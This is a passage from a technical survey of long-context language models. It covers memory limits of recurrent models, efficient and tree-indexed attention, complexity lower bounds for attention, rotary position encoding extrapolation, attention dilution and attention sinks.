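$$\text{error} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A model whose state is more than one bit too small copies more than half of the strings incorrectly, and each further missing bit halves its chance of an exact copy.

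Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that can do the task. At each step it takes the last $n$ tokens it wrote, finds where the same run occurred in the input, and outputs the token that came next. This fails only if a run of $n$ tokens appears twice in the input. For a random string, the probability of this is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. With 1,000 random letters and runs of eight, it is less than five in a million. The transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

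The comparison depends on what counts as memory. The transformer's parameters hardly grow with the input, but its cache grows in proportion to it, which Jelassi and colleagues note is close to the minimum their own bound requires. The recurrent model does worse because its state is fixed by definition. This describes the two designs fairly, but it doesn't show which of them uses a given number of bits better.

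### Objections to the copying bound

One objection is that the models people test have more than enough memory. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They therefore trained models on copying to see whether the gap appears where the theorem does not apply.

Mamba and a transformer, each with about 160 million parameters, learned to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, but Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples. A 300-letter string contains only 1,410 bits. In another experiment, the models trained on strings of at most 50 letters (235 bits) until all of them copied such strings perfectly. As the strings grew beyond 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' declined gradually. A transformer with the position encoding from the proof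 stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

Models pretrained on ordinary text showed the same gap. Given a phone book with 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, looked up numbers more accurately than Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion. Yet the Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size. Seventy ten-digit phone numbers contain only about 2,300 bits, so the likely cause is how well the models use their state, not its size, as with Mamba's higher loss on PG-19.

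Random strings may be the hardest case, since a model can compress natural text. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues had pretrained models copy passages of web text, both intact and with the words shuffled. Shuffling hurt both the transformers and Mamba, but it hurt Mamba more, and the largest Mamba copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages. Compressible text therefore helps a fixed-size memory, but even on unshuffled text the smallest transformer copied far better than the largest Mamba.

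The bound also assumes that the question comes after the text. Jelassi and colleagues tested a lookup task in two forms. In one, the model read a string, then received a short run of tokens from it and had to output what followed that run. In the other, it received the short run first. When the strings were longer than those in training, the recurrent models did poorly on the first form but perfectly on the second, where they only had to store the short run and detect it in the string. Someone who knows the question in advance can put it before the document, and a small memory may then be enough. But when an agent works for days on a codebase, the questions usually aren't known in advance.

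### Retrieval and written reasoning

*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves memory limits for recurrent models on tasks that, unlike copying, have a single-token answer. The tasks are returning the token at a given position, returning the token that follows a given token or run of tokens, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. A recurrent model fails at each of them on long enough inputs if its memory grows more slowly than the input. A transformer of constant size can do all of them, although the precision of its numbers has to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

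The proof divides the work between two people. Anna has the text, runs the model on it and sends the final state to Ben, who has the question. Ben continues running the model from that state and reads the answer. Anna never saw the question, so Ben can start again from the same state and ask about position 1, then position 2, and so on until he has the whole text. The state must therefore contain the whole text, which for random tokens means $n \log_2 V$ bits.

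The result still holds if the model writes out intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before it answers. The model computes every token of that reasoning from its state, so the reasoning can't recover information the state has lost. But Wen and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, that chain of thought lets recurrent models solve other problems they could not otherwise solve.

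Some tasks require retrieval even though they don't appear to. One example is deciding whether a network of $n$ points and connecting lines is a tree, meaning that exactly one path links any two points. Suppose two of the points are hubs and each of the other $n-2$ points is connected to one of them, forming two separate stars. A last line connects two consecutively numbered non-hub points, $k$ and $k+1$. If they belong to different hubs, the line joins the stars into a tree, and if they share a hub, it creates a loop. A model that reads this line last can answer correctly for every $k$ only if it has stored which consecutive points share a hub, and that takes $n-3$ bits.

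Wen and colleagues trained small Mamba models and transformers on this problem with 16, 32 and 64 points. With chain of thought, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the number of points grew, which they describe as consistent with the theory. This is weak support, because solving the 64-point version takes little memory. As it reads the input, a program only has to record which connected group each point belongs to, at six bits per point, and whether it has seen a loop. This takes 385 bits, which fit in 13 numbers of 32 bits. As in the copying experiments, the failure was probably due to learning rather than memory size.

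Wen and colleagues prove that the length of text a recurrent model can retrieve from is at most proportional to the size of its state. They stress that this does not rule out retrieval by recurrent models, so the theorem is more modest than the paper's title might suggest. Their definition of a recurrent model also includes sliding windows and methods that discard parts of the KV cache, since these keep a fixed amount of data too.

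They also proved that the limit can be removed. With chain of thought, a recurrent model that can search its own input with regular expressions (patterns for matching text) can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Adding a single attention layer at the end of the network has the same effect. Looking up what follows a given token isn't enough, because this can't find a token by its position. Both successful methods keep the full text or a cache of it, so their memory grows with the input again, but much more slowly than if every layer used attention. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B stores 4,096 bytes per token, which is 4.1 GB for a million tokens, compared with 131 GB for all its layers.

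### Why fast attention slows down when it cannot see ahead

If memory has to grow, the remaining question is how much computation is needed to search it for each token. Zhang and colleagues describe a problem they call efficiency degradation, in which a method whose running time is linear in the length of a text becomes quadratic or nearly quadratic when it has to predict the next token.

Researchers developed many fast attention methods for tasks such as summarising an article, where the whole text is available from the start. Each query may attend to every token, so a model can compress the $n$ keys once into $r$ summary vectors. Every query is then compared with the same $r$ summaries, which takes about $nr$ comparisons in total.

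When a language model predicts the next token, the query at position $t$ may use only the tokens up to $t$. A summary of the whole text would include the tokens the model has to predict. Each position therefore needs a summary of its own past, so a text of $n$ tokens needs $n$ different summaries. A model that builds every summary from scratch processes as many tokens in total as full attention does.

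Some methods avoid this by using running totals. Random feature attention, for example, replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that turns a query or key into a list of features. The sum over past tokens then no longer involves the query, and the model can update it once per token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t) \otimes v_t, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)$$

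The output for a query is $\phi(q_t)^\top S_t$ divided by $\phi(q_t) \cdot z_t$. The computation per token is constant, although during training the model must also hold the totals for every position. Zhang and colleagues' own method also belongs in this group, since its summary is a running average. But these totals have a fixed size, so the bit count applies to them.

### Blocks of constant size

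A model can instead cut the text into blocks of $l$ tokens and summarise each block when it is complete. Such a summary never changes, and the store of summaries grows with the text. At position $t$ there are about $t/l$ of them, and a query that scores each one once brings the total to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{t}{l} \approx \frac{n^2}{2l}$$

The running time is still quadratic. The block size only divides it by a constant, and if each block needs several summary vectors, the running time goes back up by the same factor.

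Zhang and colleagues give the Long-Short Transformer as an example. When this model can see a full text of length $n$, it compresses the text into a fixed number of vectors, and its computation grows linearly with $n$. For next-token prediction, it divides the text into segments of length $l$ and compresses each separately, which requires computation of order $n^2/l$.

Another of their examples, EVA, shows why fixing the number of blocks does not solve the problem. With $c$ blocks, its computation is proportional to $nc$, which is linear in $n$ if $c$ stays constant. But then each block must cover $n/c$ tokens. With 64 blocks, a summary covers about 15,600 tokens in a text of a million, and about 156,000 in a text of ten million. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers can hold fewer than 800 random tokens. If the final length of the text is unknown, the model also cannot choose a block size proportional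 to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the block size as constant, which makes $c$ grow with $n$ and the computation quadratic.

A compromise is to let the block size grow as $\sqrt{n}$. Each query then scores about $\sqrt{n}$ summaries and reads one or a few blocks of $\sqrt{n}$ tokens, so the total over $n$ queries grows as $n^{1.5}$. As the text grew, the model would have to merge its blocks into larger ones, and each summary would still cover more text.

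With blocks of 128 tokens, a text of a million tokens needs about $4 \times 10^9$ comparisons per head and layer. A text of ten million needs $4 \times 10^{11}$, almost as many as full attention needs for a million. Because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, blocks of 128 let a model read a text about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11$ times as long with the same number of comparisons.

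### Two levels and trees

An obvious improvement is to summarise the summaries. Suppose a model combines every 128 blocks into a group of 16,384 tokens. For each query, it scores all the groups, picks the best eight, and scores the $8 \times 128 = 1{,}024$ blocks inside them. This removes most of the work at a million tokens, but the number of groups still grows in proportion to the text. For this reason, Kubicek and colleagues classify any index with a fixed number of levels as linear per query, and therefore quadratic for the whole text.

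Suppose each node of a tree covers eight nodes of the level below, and a query keeps the best eight nodes at every level. The query then scores 64 candidates per level, and a text eight times as long adds only one level. For a text of length $n$, the work per query grows with $\log n$ and the total work with $n \log n$.

| Index (comparisons per head and layer) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 100 million |
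|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attention) | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | $5 \times 10^{13}$ | $5 \times 10^{15}$ |
| One level, blocks of 128 | $3.9 \times 10^{9}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Two levels, 128 blocks per group | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Tree over blocks of 128 | $2.1 \times 10^{8}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{9}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ |

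The running time of the two-level index looks almost linear up to ten million tokens, because most of its work is the constant 1,024 comparisons inside the chosen groups. Beyond about 34 million tokens, scoring the groups takes more work than those comparisons, and the growth becomes mostly quadratic.

The table covers only the search. If each query also reads eight blocks of 128 tokens, this adds $10^9$ comparisons per million tokens under every index. At a million tokens, reading takes about five times as many comparisons as searching the tree, so a better index would reduce the total only slightly. Even at ten million, replacing the two-level index with the tree reduces the combined work only from about $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ comparisons to $1.3 \times 10^{10}$. At that length, the one-level index needs far more work than either. That matches what Kubicek and colleagues measured in GLM-5.3-Flash,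 where finding the keys took 98% of a sparse layer's prefill time at ten million tokens. They note that common ways to speed up the search, such as merging every four keys into one or reusing one layer's selection in the next, also reduce its work only by a constant factor.

Trees avoid efficiency degradation because a node never changes once it is complete. In *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026), the model adds a node to the first level every $C$ tokens and to the next level every $C^2$ tokens, where $C$ is the block size. Building the tree over a whole text therefore takes computation proportional to the text's length.

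Searching a tree can miss the key that matters, because the search skips a large group if its summary doesn't reflect that key. Lufkin and colleagues say that finding exactly the keys with the most attention weight requires scoring the entire cache, and that a model would need full quadratic attention to retrieve arbitrary tokens from a random text. The second claim is plausible for an index made of summaries, since random keys give a summary nothing to capture. But it can't be true of every program, since a hash table finds an exact match among random tokens in about the same time however many there are. Search is hard when the program must find the best match among many poor ones, and the proofs about attention deal with this case.

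### Proofs that attention needs quadratic time

An algorithm is *subquadratic* if its running time grows more slowly than the square of the input length. In 2022 and 2023, several researchers proved that no subquadratic algorithm can compute attention accurately on every input if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a widely believed conjecture, is true. SETH is about $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $N$ variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause names at most $k$ variables. Trying all assignments takes about $2^N$ steps, and SETH says that no algorithm does much better when $k$ is large. Formally, for any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\epsilon)N}$ steps.

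The proofs connect $k$-SAT to attention through the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of $n$ vectors made of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some vector in one list has a dot product of zero with some vector in the other. To turn a $k$-SAT formula into this problem, the reduction splits the formula's $N$ variables into two halves and lists all $2^{N/2}$ assignments of each half. Each assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each half, have a dot product of zero exactly when their assignments together satisfy every clause, so the formula has a solution exactly when an orthogonal pair exists. With $n = 2^{N/2}$ vectors in each list, an algorithm that takes $n^{2-\delta}$ steps would solve the formula in $2^{(1-\delta/2)N}$ steps, which SETH rules out.

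Attention can solve the orthogonal vectors problem. In a simple version, each vector $a$ from the first list becomes a query, and each vector $b$ from the second becomes a key with score $-c\,(a \cdot b)$ and value 1. One extra key always scores $-c/2$ and has value 0. If some $b$ is orthogonal to $a$, it scores 0 and outweighs the extra key, so the output is close to 1. If no $b$ is orthogonal to $a$, every $b$ scores $-c$ or lower and the extra key gets most of the weight, so the output is close to 0, and at most $1/n$ when $c = 4 \ln n$. A fast and accurate attention algorithm would therefore find orthogonal pairs quickly, and so solve $k$-SAT quickly.

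*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) used SETH to prove quadratic lower bounds for many forms of attention. It also identified an exception: if the score is a polynomial in the query and key, linear time is possible. The reason is the same one that makes running totals work. For instance,

$$(q \cdot k)^2 = \sum_{i,j} (q_i q_j)(k_i k_j)$$

so a model can add up the products $k_i k_j$ over past tokens without knowing the query.

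Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that how fast attention can be approximated depends on $B$, the largest entry in the queries and keys. If $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, a polynomial approximates the exponential well enough for an almost linear algorithm. If $B$ grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$, any algorithm that runs in time $n^{2-\delta}$ would contradict SETH. This threshold makes sense because one key can outweigh $n$ others only if its score is higher by about $\ln n$, which is 13.8 at a million tokens, and products of entries of size $\sqrt{\ln n}$ reach about that level. Below the threshold, no single token can dominate, and attention is close to a smooth average. Linear attention faces the same trade-off between speed and exact recall.

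Later work examined how many dimensions the vectors need. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) gives an algorithm that takes about $n^{2-1/d}$ steps for any constant dimension $d$, even when the entries are large. For the 128 dimensions of a head in Llama-3.1-8B, the saving at a million tokens is a factor of $10^{6/128}$, or about 1.1, and the logarithmic factors omitted from the formula would more than cancel it. The paper's lower bounds assume SETH and also cover randomised algorithms. Their proofs use the orthogonal vectors problem and the related problem of finding the pair with the largest dot product.

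These results do not rule out the indexes described above, because they concern only the worst possible input. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* identifies typical inputs as an open question. The results are also compatible with any constant-factor saving, and with approximations that do well on real text but badly on inputs constructed from a logic formula.

### The refutation of the hypothesis

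In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves $k$-SAT, for every fixed $k$, in time $2^{O(N \log\log N/\sqrt{\log N})}$ multiplied by a polynomial, with a computer-checked proof in Lean. The exponent grows more slowly than $N$, so the algorithm refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3-SAT. Anthropic independently announced an algorithm that also takes $2^{o(N)}$ steps.

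The reductions from $k$-SAT to attention remain correct. A fast attention algorithm would still give a fast $k$-SAT algorithm, but that would no longer contradict anything, so the quadratic lower bounds for attention that rest on SETH are no longer supported. No proof now rules out an exact attention algorithm that takes, say, $n^{1.9}$ steps on every input. The memory bounds are unaffected because they come from counting states and don't assume that any problem is hard.

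But losing the proof that a problem is hard doesn't provide a fast algorithm for it. Lance Fortnow (2026) makes this point in *The Exponential Time Refutation* about all the results that assumed the two hypotheses, including the hardness of orthogonal vectors. The new algorithms solve $k$-SAT, and the conversion runs only from $k$-SAT to orthogonal vectors. The reverse conversion fails for almost every input. Two lists of about a million vectors ($2^{20}$) with 100 entries each contain about 210 million bits. A 3-SAT formula that converts into lists of that length has 40 variables, and one bit for each of the 79,040 possible clauses is enough to describe it. Nearly all sets of vectors therefore come from no such formula, and the same is true of a language model's queries and keys.

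Researchers are already looking for a replacement for SETH. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) relies on a new hypothesis about formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows. OpenAI's algorithm has no guarantee for such formulas. The paper uses the hypothesis to recover the hardness of orthogonal vectors and, with it, the quadratic limits for problems such as edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another. Since the proofs about attention also rely on the hardness of orthogonal vectors, a similar argument could probably restore at least some of them. However, the new hypothesis has had only weeks of scrutiny, and SETH was refuted after more than twenty years. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make unconditional lower bounds more important, and studies orthogonal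 vectors for constant-depth computation, which is much more limited than an ordinary program.

Even a subquadratic algorithm for attention might not be useful. In the same month, Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Its running time of $O(n^{1.9992})$ refuted another old conjecture, that the time must grow essentially as $n^2$. For a list of a million numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the time.

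## Experiments on full attention beyond its training length

A full KV cache satisfies every memory bound described so far, but models that keep one usually still fail on inputs longer than their training length. Huang (2024), in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?*, tested a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters and a training length of 2,000 tokens on RULER. The transformer averaged 37% at 2,000 tokens and 0.3% at 4,000. Sheared-LLaMA, a model of the same size with a training length of 4,000, fell from 58% to zero when the input doubled. Perplexity can also rise sharply. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, measured Llama-2's perplexity on academic papers as 3.8 at its training length of 4,000 tokens and 8,500 at 8,000.

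When an input is longer than any in the training data, some tokens are farther apart than any two were in training, and the key each query needs to match competes with more keys for attention weight.

### Rotary position encoding

The attention formula takes no account of word order, so a transformer usually needs some extra signal for position. According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), the predominant method is rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the LLaMA, GPT and DeepSeek models use. It splits each query and key of $d$ numbers into $d/2$ pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position $t$, pair $i$ turns by $t\theta_i$, where

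$$\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1$$

The constant $b$, called the base, is usually between 10,000 and 1,000,000. Because the query and the key both turn, their dot product depends only on the distance $m$ between them:

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos(m\theta_i + \phi_i)$$

Here $|q_i|$ and $|k_i|$ are the lengths of the two points in pair $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the angle between them before any rotation.

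The pairs turn at very different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives figures for a head of 128 dimensions with Llama 3's base of 500,000. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes 5,215 full turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. If 32,768 is the training length, the slowest pair never turns by more than 4.6 degrees during training, so its cosine stays close to +1. At a distance of a million tokens, it turns by 141 degrees and its cosine falls to −0.77. The fast pairs pass through every angle many times during training, but 22 of the 64 pairs do not complete a turn, and all of these reach new angles on longer inputs.

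Han and colleagues found that the largest attention scores in Llama-2 rose well above their usual range once the text passed 4,000 tokens.

### Repairs to the position encoding

ALiBi, from 2021, uses no rotation. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance $m$ from each score, giving $q \cdot k - c\,m$ for a fixed slope $c$. A distance not seen in training therefore only makes the penalty larger. But even with a slope as gentle as 1/256, the score of a key 64,000 tokens back drops by 250, which no plausible match can offset. ALiBi therefore acts much like a sliding window with a gradual cutoff.

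In *Scale-invariant Attention*, Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025) trained small models on sequences of 4,000 tokens and tested them on up to 64,000. With ALiBi, the loss stayed flat (3.28 nats per token at 4,000 tokens and 3.27 at 64,000), but accuracy on a needle test fell from 96% to 0.3%. ALiBi does not always keep the loss flat. MPT-7B, a larger ALiBi model that Han and colleagues tested, had a perplexity of 1,100 at 8,000 tokens, twice the training length they list for it.

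Position interpolation, from 2023, keeps the rotation but divides every position by $s$, the ratio of the new length to the training length. For a model extended from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, $s$ is 8, so token 32,000 gets the angles that token 4,000 used to have, and no angle leaves the training range. Neighbouring tokens now differ by only an eighth of the former angle and are harder for the model to tell apart. Some fine-tuning on long text helps, but Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) report in *YaRN* that output still began to degrade beyond about $s = 8$.

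YaRN itself stretches only the pairs that need it. Let $r_i$ be the number of turns that pair $i$ makes over the training length. The new speed of the pair is

$$\theta_i' = (1-\gamma_i)\,\frac{\theta_i}{s} + \gamma_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \min\!\Big(1, \max\!\Big(0, \frac{r_i - 1}{31}\Big)\Big)$$

YaRN fully interpolates pairs that make less than one turn and keeps the speed of pairs that make more than 32, so nearby tokens stay as distinct as before. For Llama 2, with a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096, this fully interpolates the 18 slowest pairs, leaves the 21 fastest unchanged and partly interpolates the 25 in between. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by $(1 + 0.1 \ln s)^2$, a formula that Peng and colleagues fitted to minimize perplexity.

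"YaRN: Efficient Context Window Extension of Large Language Models" extended Llama 2's context 16-fold with 400 steps of fine-tuning on PG-19, split into pieces of 64,000 tokens. The fine-tuning used about 1.7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the original training data. After 200 more steps with the extension factor $s$ set to 32, the model worked at 128,000 tokens, as measured by perplexity on long documents, although no piece of training text was longer than 64,000. Without any fine-tuning, a version that adjusts $s$ as the text grows extended the context by a little more than a factor of two.

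LongRoPE2 is based on the observation that a training text of 8,000 tokens contains few real dependencies that long, so the slow pairs are trained less than the training length suggests. According to *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), the method searches for a separate stretching factor for each pair, guided by perplexity on needle tests, and requires that slower pairs be stretched at least as much as faster ones. During fine-tuning, short texts use the original angles and long texts use the stretched ones, which protects performance on short inputs. The method extended LLaMA3-8B from a training length of 8,000 tokens to an effective length of 128,000.

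All the large extensions involved fine-tuning. Leng and colleagues estimated that changing the position encoding alone extends the context by a small multiple of the training length.

### Rotary encoding in 2026

YaRN is still used in production, and *RoVE* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4 as an example. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* now offers a better explanation of why interpolation works. It finds that natural language is roughly self-similar, so the dependencies in a long text look like enlarged copies of those in a short one. Interpolation fails when a dependency does not grow with the text. For example, it would break a rule such as "copy the token exactly 20 places back", because dividing the positions by 8 makes a distance of 160 look like 20.

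The choice of RoPE base is disputed. Developers have raised it from 10,000 to 500,000 or more, partly in the hope of better length extrapolation. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found that in every model they examined, one pair of dimensions has unusually large values in its queries and keys. It is roughly the pair that makes 0.58 of a turn over the training length, so its position can be predicted from the base and that length. Slower pairs seem to do little, and a large base makes many pairs this slow. Switching off rotation in the slowest quarter of Llama-3-8B's pairs left its perplexity at 2.29, though in Phi-3 the same change raised it from 2.84 to 46.

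Oka and colleagues therefore tried setting the base equal to the training length, which makes nearly all the pairs useful. They trained small models on 512-token pieces of Wikipedia and then fine-tuned them on 1,512-token pieces with YaRN. The table gives perplexity at four input lengths.

| Base during fine-tuning | 512 tokens | 3,512 | 15,512 | 25,512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,512 (the training length) | 19.62 | 17.65 | 20.51 | 23.19 |
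| 10,000 | 19.10 | 18.37 | 52.59 | 85.88 |
| 500,000 | 19.14 | 18.34 | 35.57 | 50.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.07 | 18.72 | 66.89 | over 100 |

The matched base is slightly worse on short inputs and far better at 17 times the training length. *Sliding Critical Band in RoPE-based Length Extrapolation* instead explains why larger bases should help extrapolation. The table partly supports this, since 500,000 beats 10,000 on the two longest inputs, but 1,000,000 does worse than either. Perplexity may also make the small base look better than it is. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) found that a badly chosen base can keep perplexity low while the model loses the ability to retrieve information from far back in the input.

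*CoPE* (2026) fades out the slow pairs and reports gains over plain rotary encoding, both within its training length of 64,000 tokens and up to 256,000.

Wu and colleagues argue that rotary encoding has a limit that no choice of rotation speeds removes. They define two failures. In semantic reversal, a query scores one key above another at the same position, but the order flips when both keys move farther away. For example, the query "country" should score "France" above "chair", but at some distances it scores "chair" higher. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token barely changes its score. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions, but over a long text their sum fluctuates almost like random noise, which can cause reversals. Slow pairs are steady but barely change when a key moves by one token. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any given score comparison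 has a length beyond which one of the two failures must occur.

The theorem concerns one comparison in one head, so a model might still work if some heads specialised in content and others in position. Across 49 task settings, the main problem was reversal in reasoning tasks and insensitivity in retrieval tasks. Rescaling the fast pairs accordingly, with no training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the largest gains, but they suggest that trained models do not use their rotary pairs very well.

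### Dilution

Suppose the position encoding worked perfectly. A softmax would still spread its weight more thinly as the text grew. If one key scores $\Delta$ above $n$ equal rivals, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}$$

With a margin of 10, the key's attention weight is 0.73 among 8,192 rivals and 0.02 among a million. To hold half the weight, the key needs a margin of $\ln n$, which is 9.0 for 8,192 rivals and 13.8 for a million. Training on 8,192 tokens does not require a model to learn the larger margin.

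Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposes multiplying every score by $s \ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. The weight of the best key then becomes

$$\frac{n^{s\Delta}}{n^{s\Delta} + n} = \frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

which no longer fades with length as long as $s\Delta$ is greater than 1.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove that this threshold is sharp in a simplified model where all tokens are equally similar. Below the threshold, attention tends towards a plain average and the tokens' vectors move closer together, while above it each token attends only to itself. The threshold still grows as $\ln n$ when the similarities vary within a range.

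Other theories and methods imply different rates. If scores are random draws from a bell curve, the right multiplier grows only as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, because the best of $n$ draws pulls away from the average by itself as $n$ increases. YaRN's rule corresponds to $(\ln n)^2$, since it enlarges both queries and keys. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the disagreement comes from what each theory assumes about the rivals. Let $N(g)$ be the number of keys, including the best one, that score within $g$ of it. The multiplier should be of the order of

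$$\Lambda = \max_{g > 0} \frac{\ln N(g)}{g}$$

If all $n$ keys lie within a constant gap, this grows as $\ln n$. If the gap widens as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, as it does for a normal distribution, it grows only as $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

The experiments show no universal growth rate for the multiplier either. For Qwen-7B-Chat on inputs past its training length of 8,192, perplexity was lowest when the multiplier grew as $\ln n$ to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a small GPT model that learned a separate multiplier for each length up to 1,024, the best-fitting power was 0.4 to 0.5.

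Sharpening all the scores equally has a side effect, which is that the nearest tokens lose weight as the text grows. Anson and colleagues avoid this by making the adjustment depend on distance. With their preferred settings, a score $S$ for a key $t$ tokens back becomes

$$\sqrt{2\ln(t/10 + 1) + 1}\;\, S \;-\; 2\ln(t/10 + 1)$$

At 10,000 tokens back, this multiplies the score by 3.85, then subtracts 13.8. A key with a score of 0 gets a millionth of the weight it would have had next to the query, while a score of 5 becomes 5.4. Unlike ALiBi's penalty, this one grows with the logarithm of the distance, so a strong match can overcome it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tokens 10 to 100 places back get about as much total weight as those 1,000 to 10,000 back.

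The comparison also separates the effect of dilution from that of position by including p-RoPE, a variant that leaves the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions unrotated, so they cannot reach angles not seen in training. All the models had 162 million parameters and a training length of 4,000 tokens. For the needle test, they were trained on the task for 300 more steps at that length.

| Method | Loss at 4,000 tokens | Loss at 64,000 | Needles found at 4,000 | Needles found at 64,000 |
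|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 3.261 | 5.260 | 96.2% | 0% |
| p-RoPE | 3.260 | 5.735 | 96.6% | 0% |
| RoPE, scores × $s \ln n$ | 3.260 | 3.378 | 96.5% | 6.4% |
| p-RoPE, scores × $s \ln n$ | 3.256 | 3.317 | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| p-RoPE, distance-dependent scaling | 3.244 | 3.247 | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.270 | 95.7% | 0.3% |

Removing the slow rotations did not lower the loss by itself, while rescaling the scores removed most of the increase, so dilution caused more of the increase in these models. Retrieval needed both changes. The two rows with $s \ln n$ differ by only 0.06 nats of loss at 64,000 tokens, but one model finds 6% of the needles and the other 94%. Anson and colleagues tested no model larger than 304 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the same proportions hold for models a hundred times larger.

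*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the softmax with $\alpha$-entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Adding more such tokens doesn't reduce the weight on the relevant one.

### Attention sinks and endless generation

Softmax weights always add up to one, even when a head has nothing useful to read. Trained models put the spare weight on a token whose value has little effect on the output. This token, called an attention sink, is usually the first in the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages of 2,048 tokens from novels. About 60% of the attention weight went to sinks, among which he counts the first 64 tokens, newlines and any key with more than 5% of the weight. In the layers he tested, moving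 a head's sink weight onto the 64 most recent tokens hurt the model more than switching the head off.

This explains why a sliding window breaks an ordinary pretrained model. Once the first tokens leave the window, their attention weight shifts to tokens with real content, which changes the output of every layer. Han and colleagues found a related problem in Llama-2, where the vectors of the first few tokens lie in a region far from all the others. A window without those tokens produces averages that the later layers never received in training.

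StreamingLLM and LM-Infinite, both from 2023, let each query read only the first few tokens of the text and a window of recent ones. In LM-Infinite, the window is as long as the training length, and the model treats the first tokens as if they were never farther away than that. This avoids both unseen distances and dilution, because neither the distances nor the number of keys can exceed what the model saw in training. Keeping anywhere from 5 to 100 initial tokens worked about equally well, while keeping none did substantial harm. Without retraining, Llama-2's perplexity at 8,000 tokens fell from 8,500 to 3.3. With LM-Infinite, perplexity stayed stable on as many as 200 million tokens. The cache has a fixed size, so generation can continue indefinitely.

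None of this restores the context that the window dropped. On Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, Oskin measured a RULER score of 14.8 when the model could attend only to the last 8,000 tokens, against 69.9 with full attention. To do well on the passkey test, Han and colleagues let the heads in later layers also attend to the five highest-scoring keys from the dropped middle. This requires keeping the middle of the cache, which makes the method a form of sparse attention.

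### Training on longer text

Training on longer sequences addresses both problems, since it exposes the model to the larger distances and allows it to learn the larger margins. Han and colleagues report that a version of MPT-7B fine-tuned on sequences of up to 65,000 tokens had a perplexity of 3.6 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 1,600 for the original.

Training on long sequences takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. Reading 65,536 tokens as one sequence takes 16 times as many comparisons as reading them in pieces of 4,096. For a million tokens the factor is about 244. To calculate the gradients, training also has to store or recompute every layer's intermediate results for the whole sequence. Developers therefore do most of the pretraining on short sequences and a small final part on long ones, an approach Anson and colleagues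 describe as often sufficient and now widespread.

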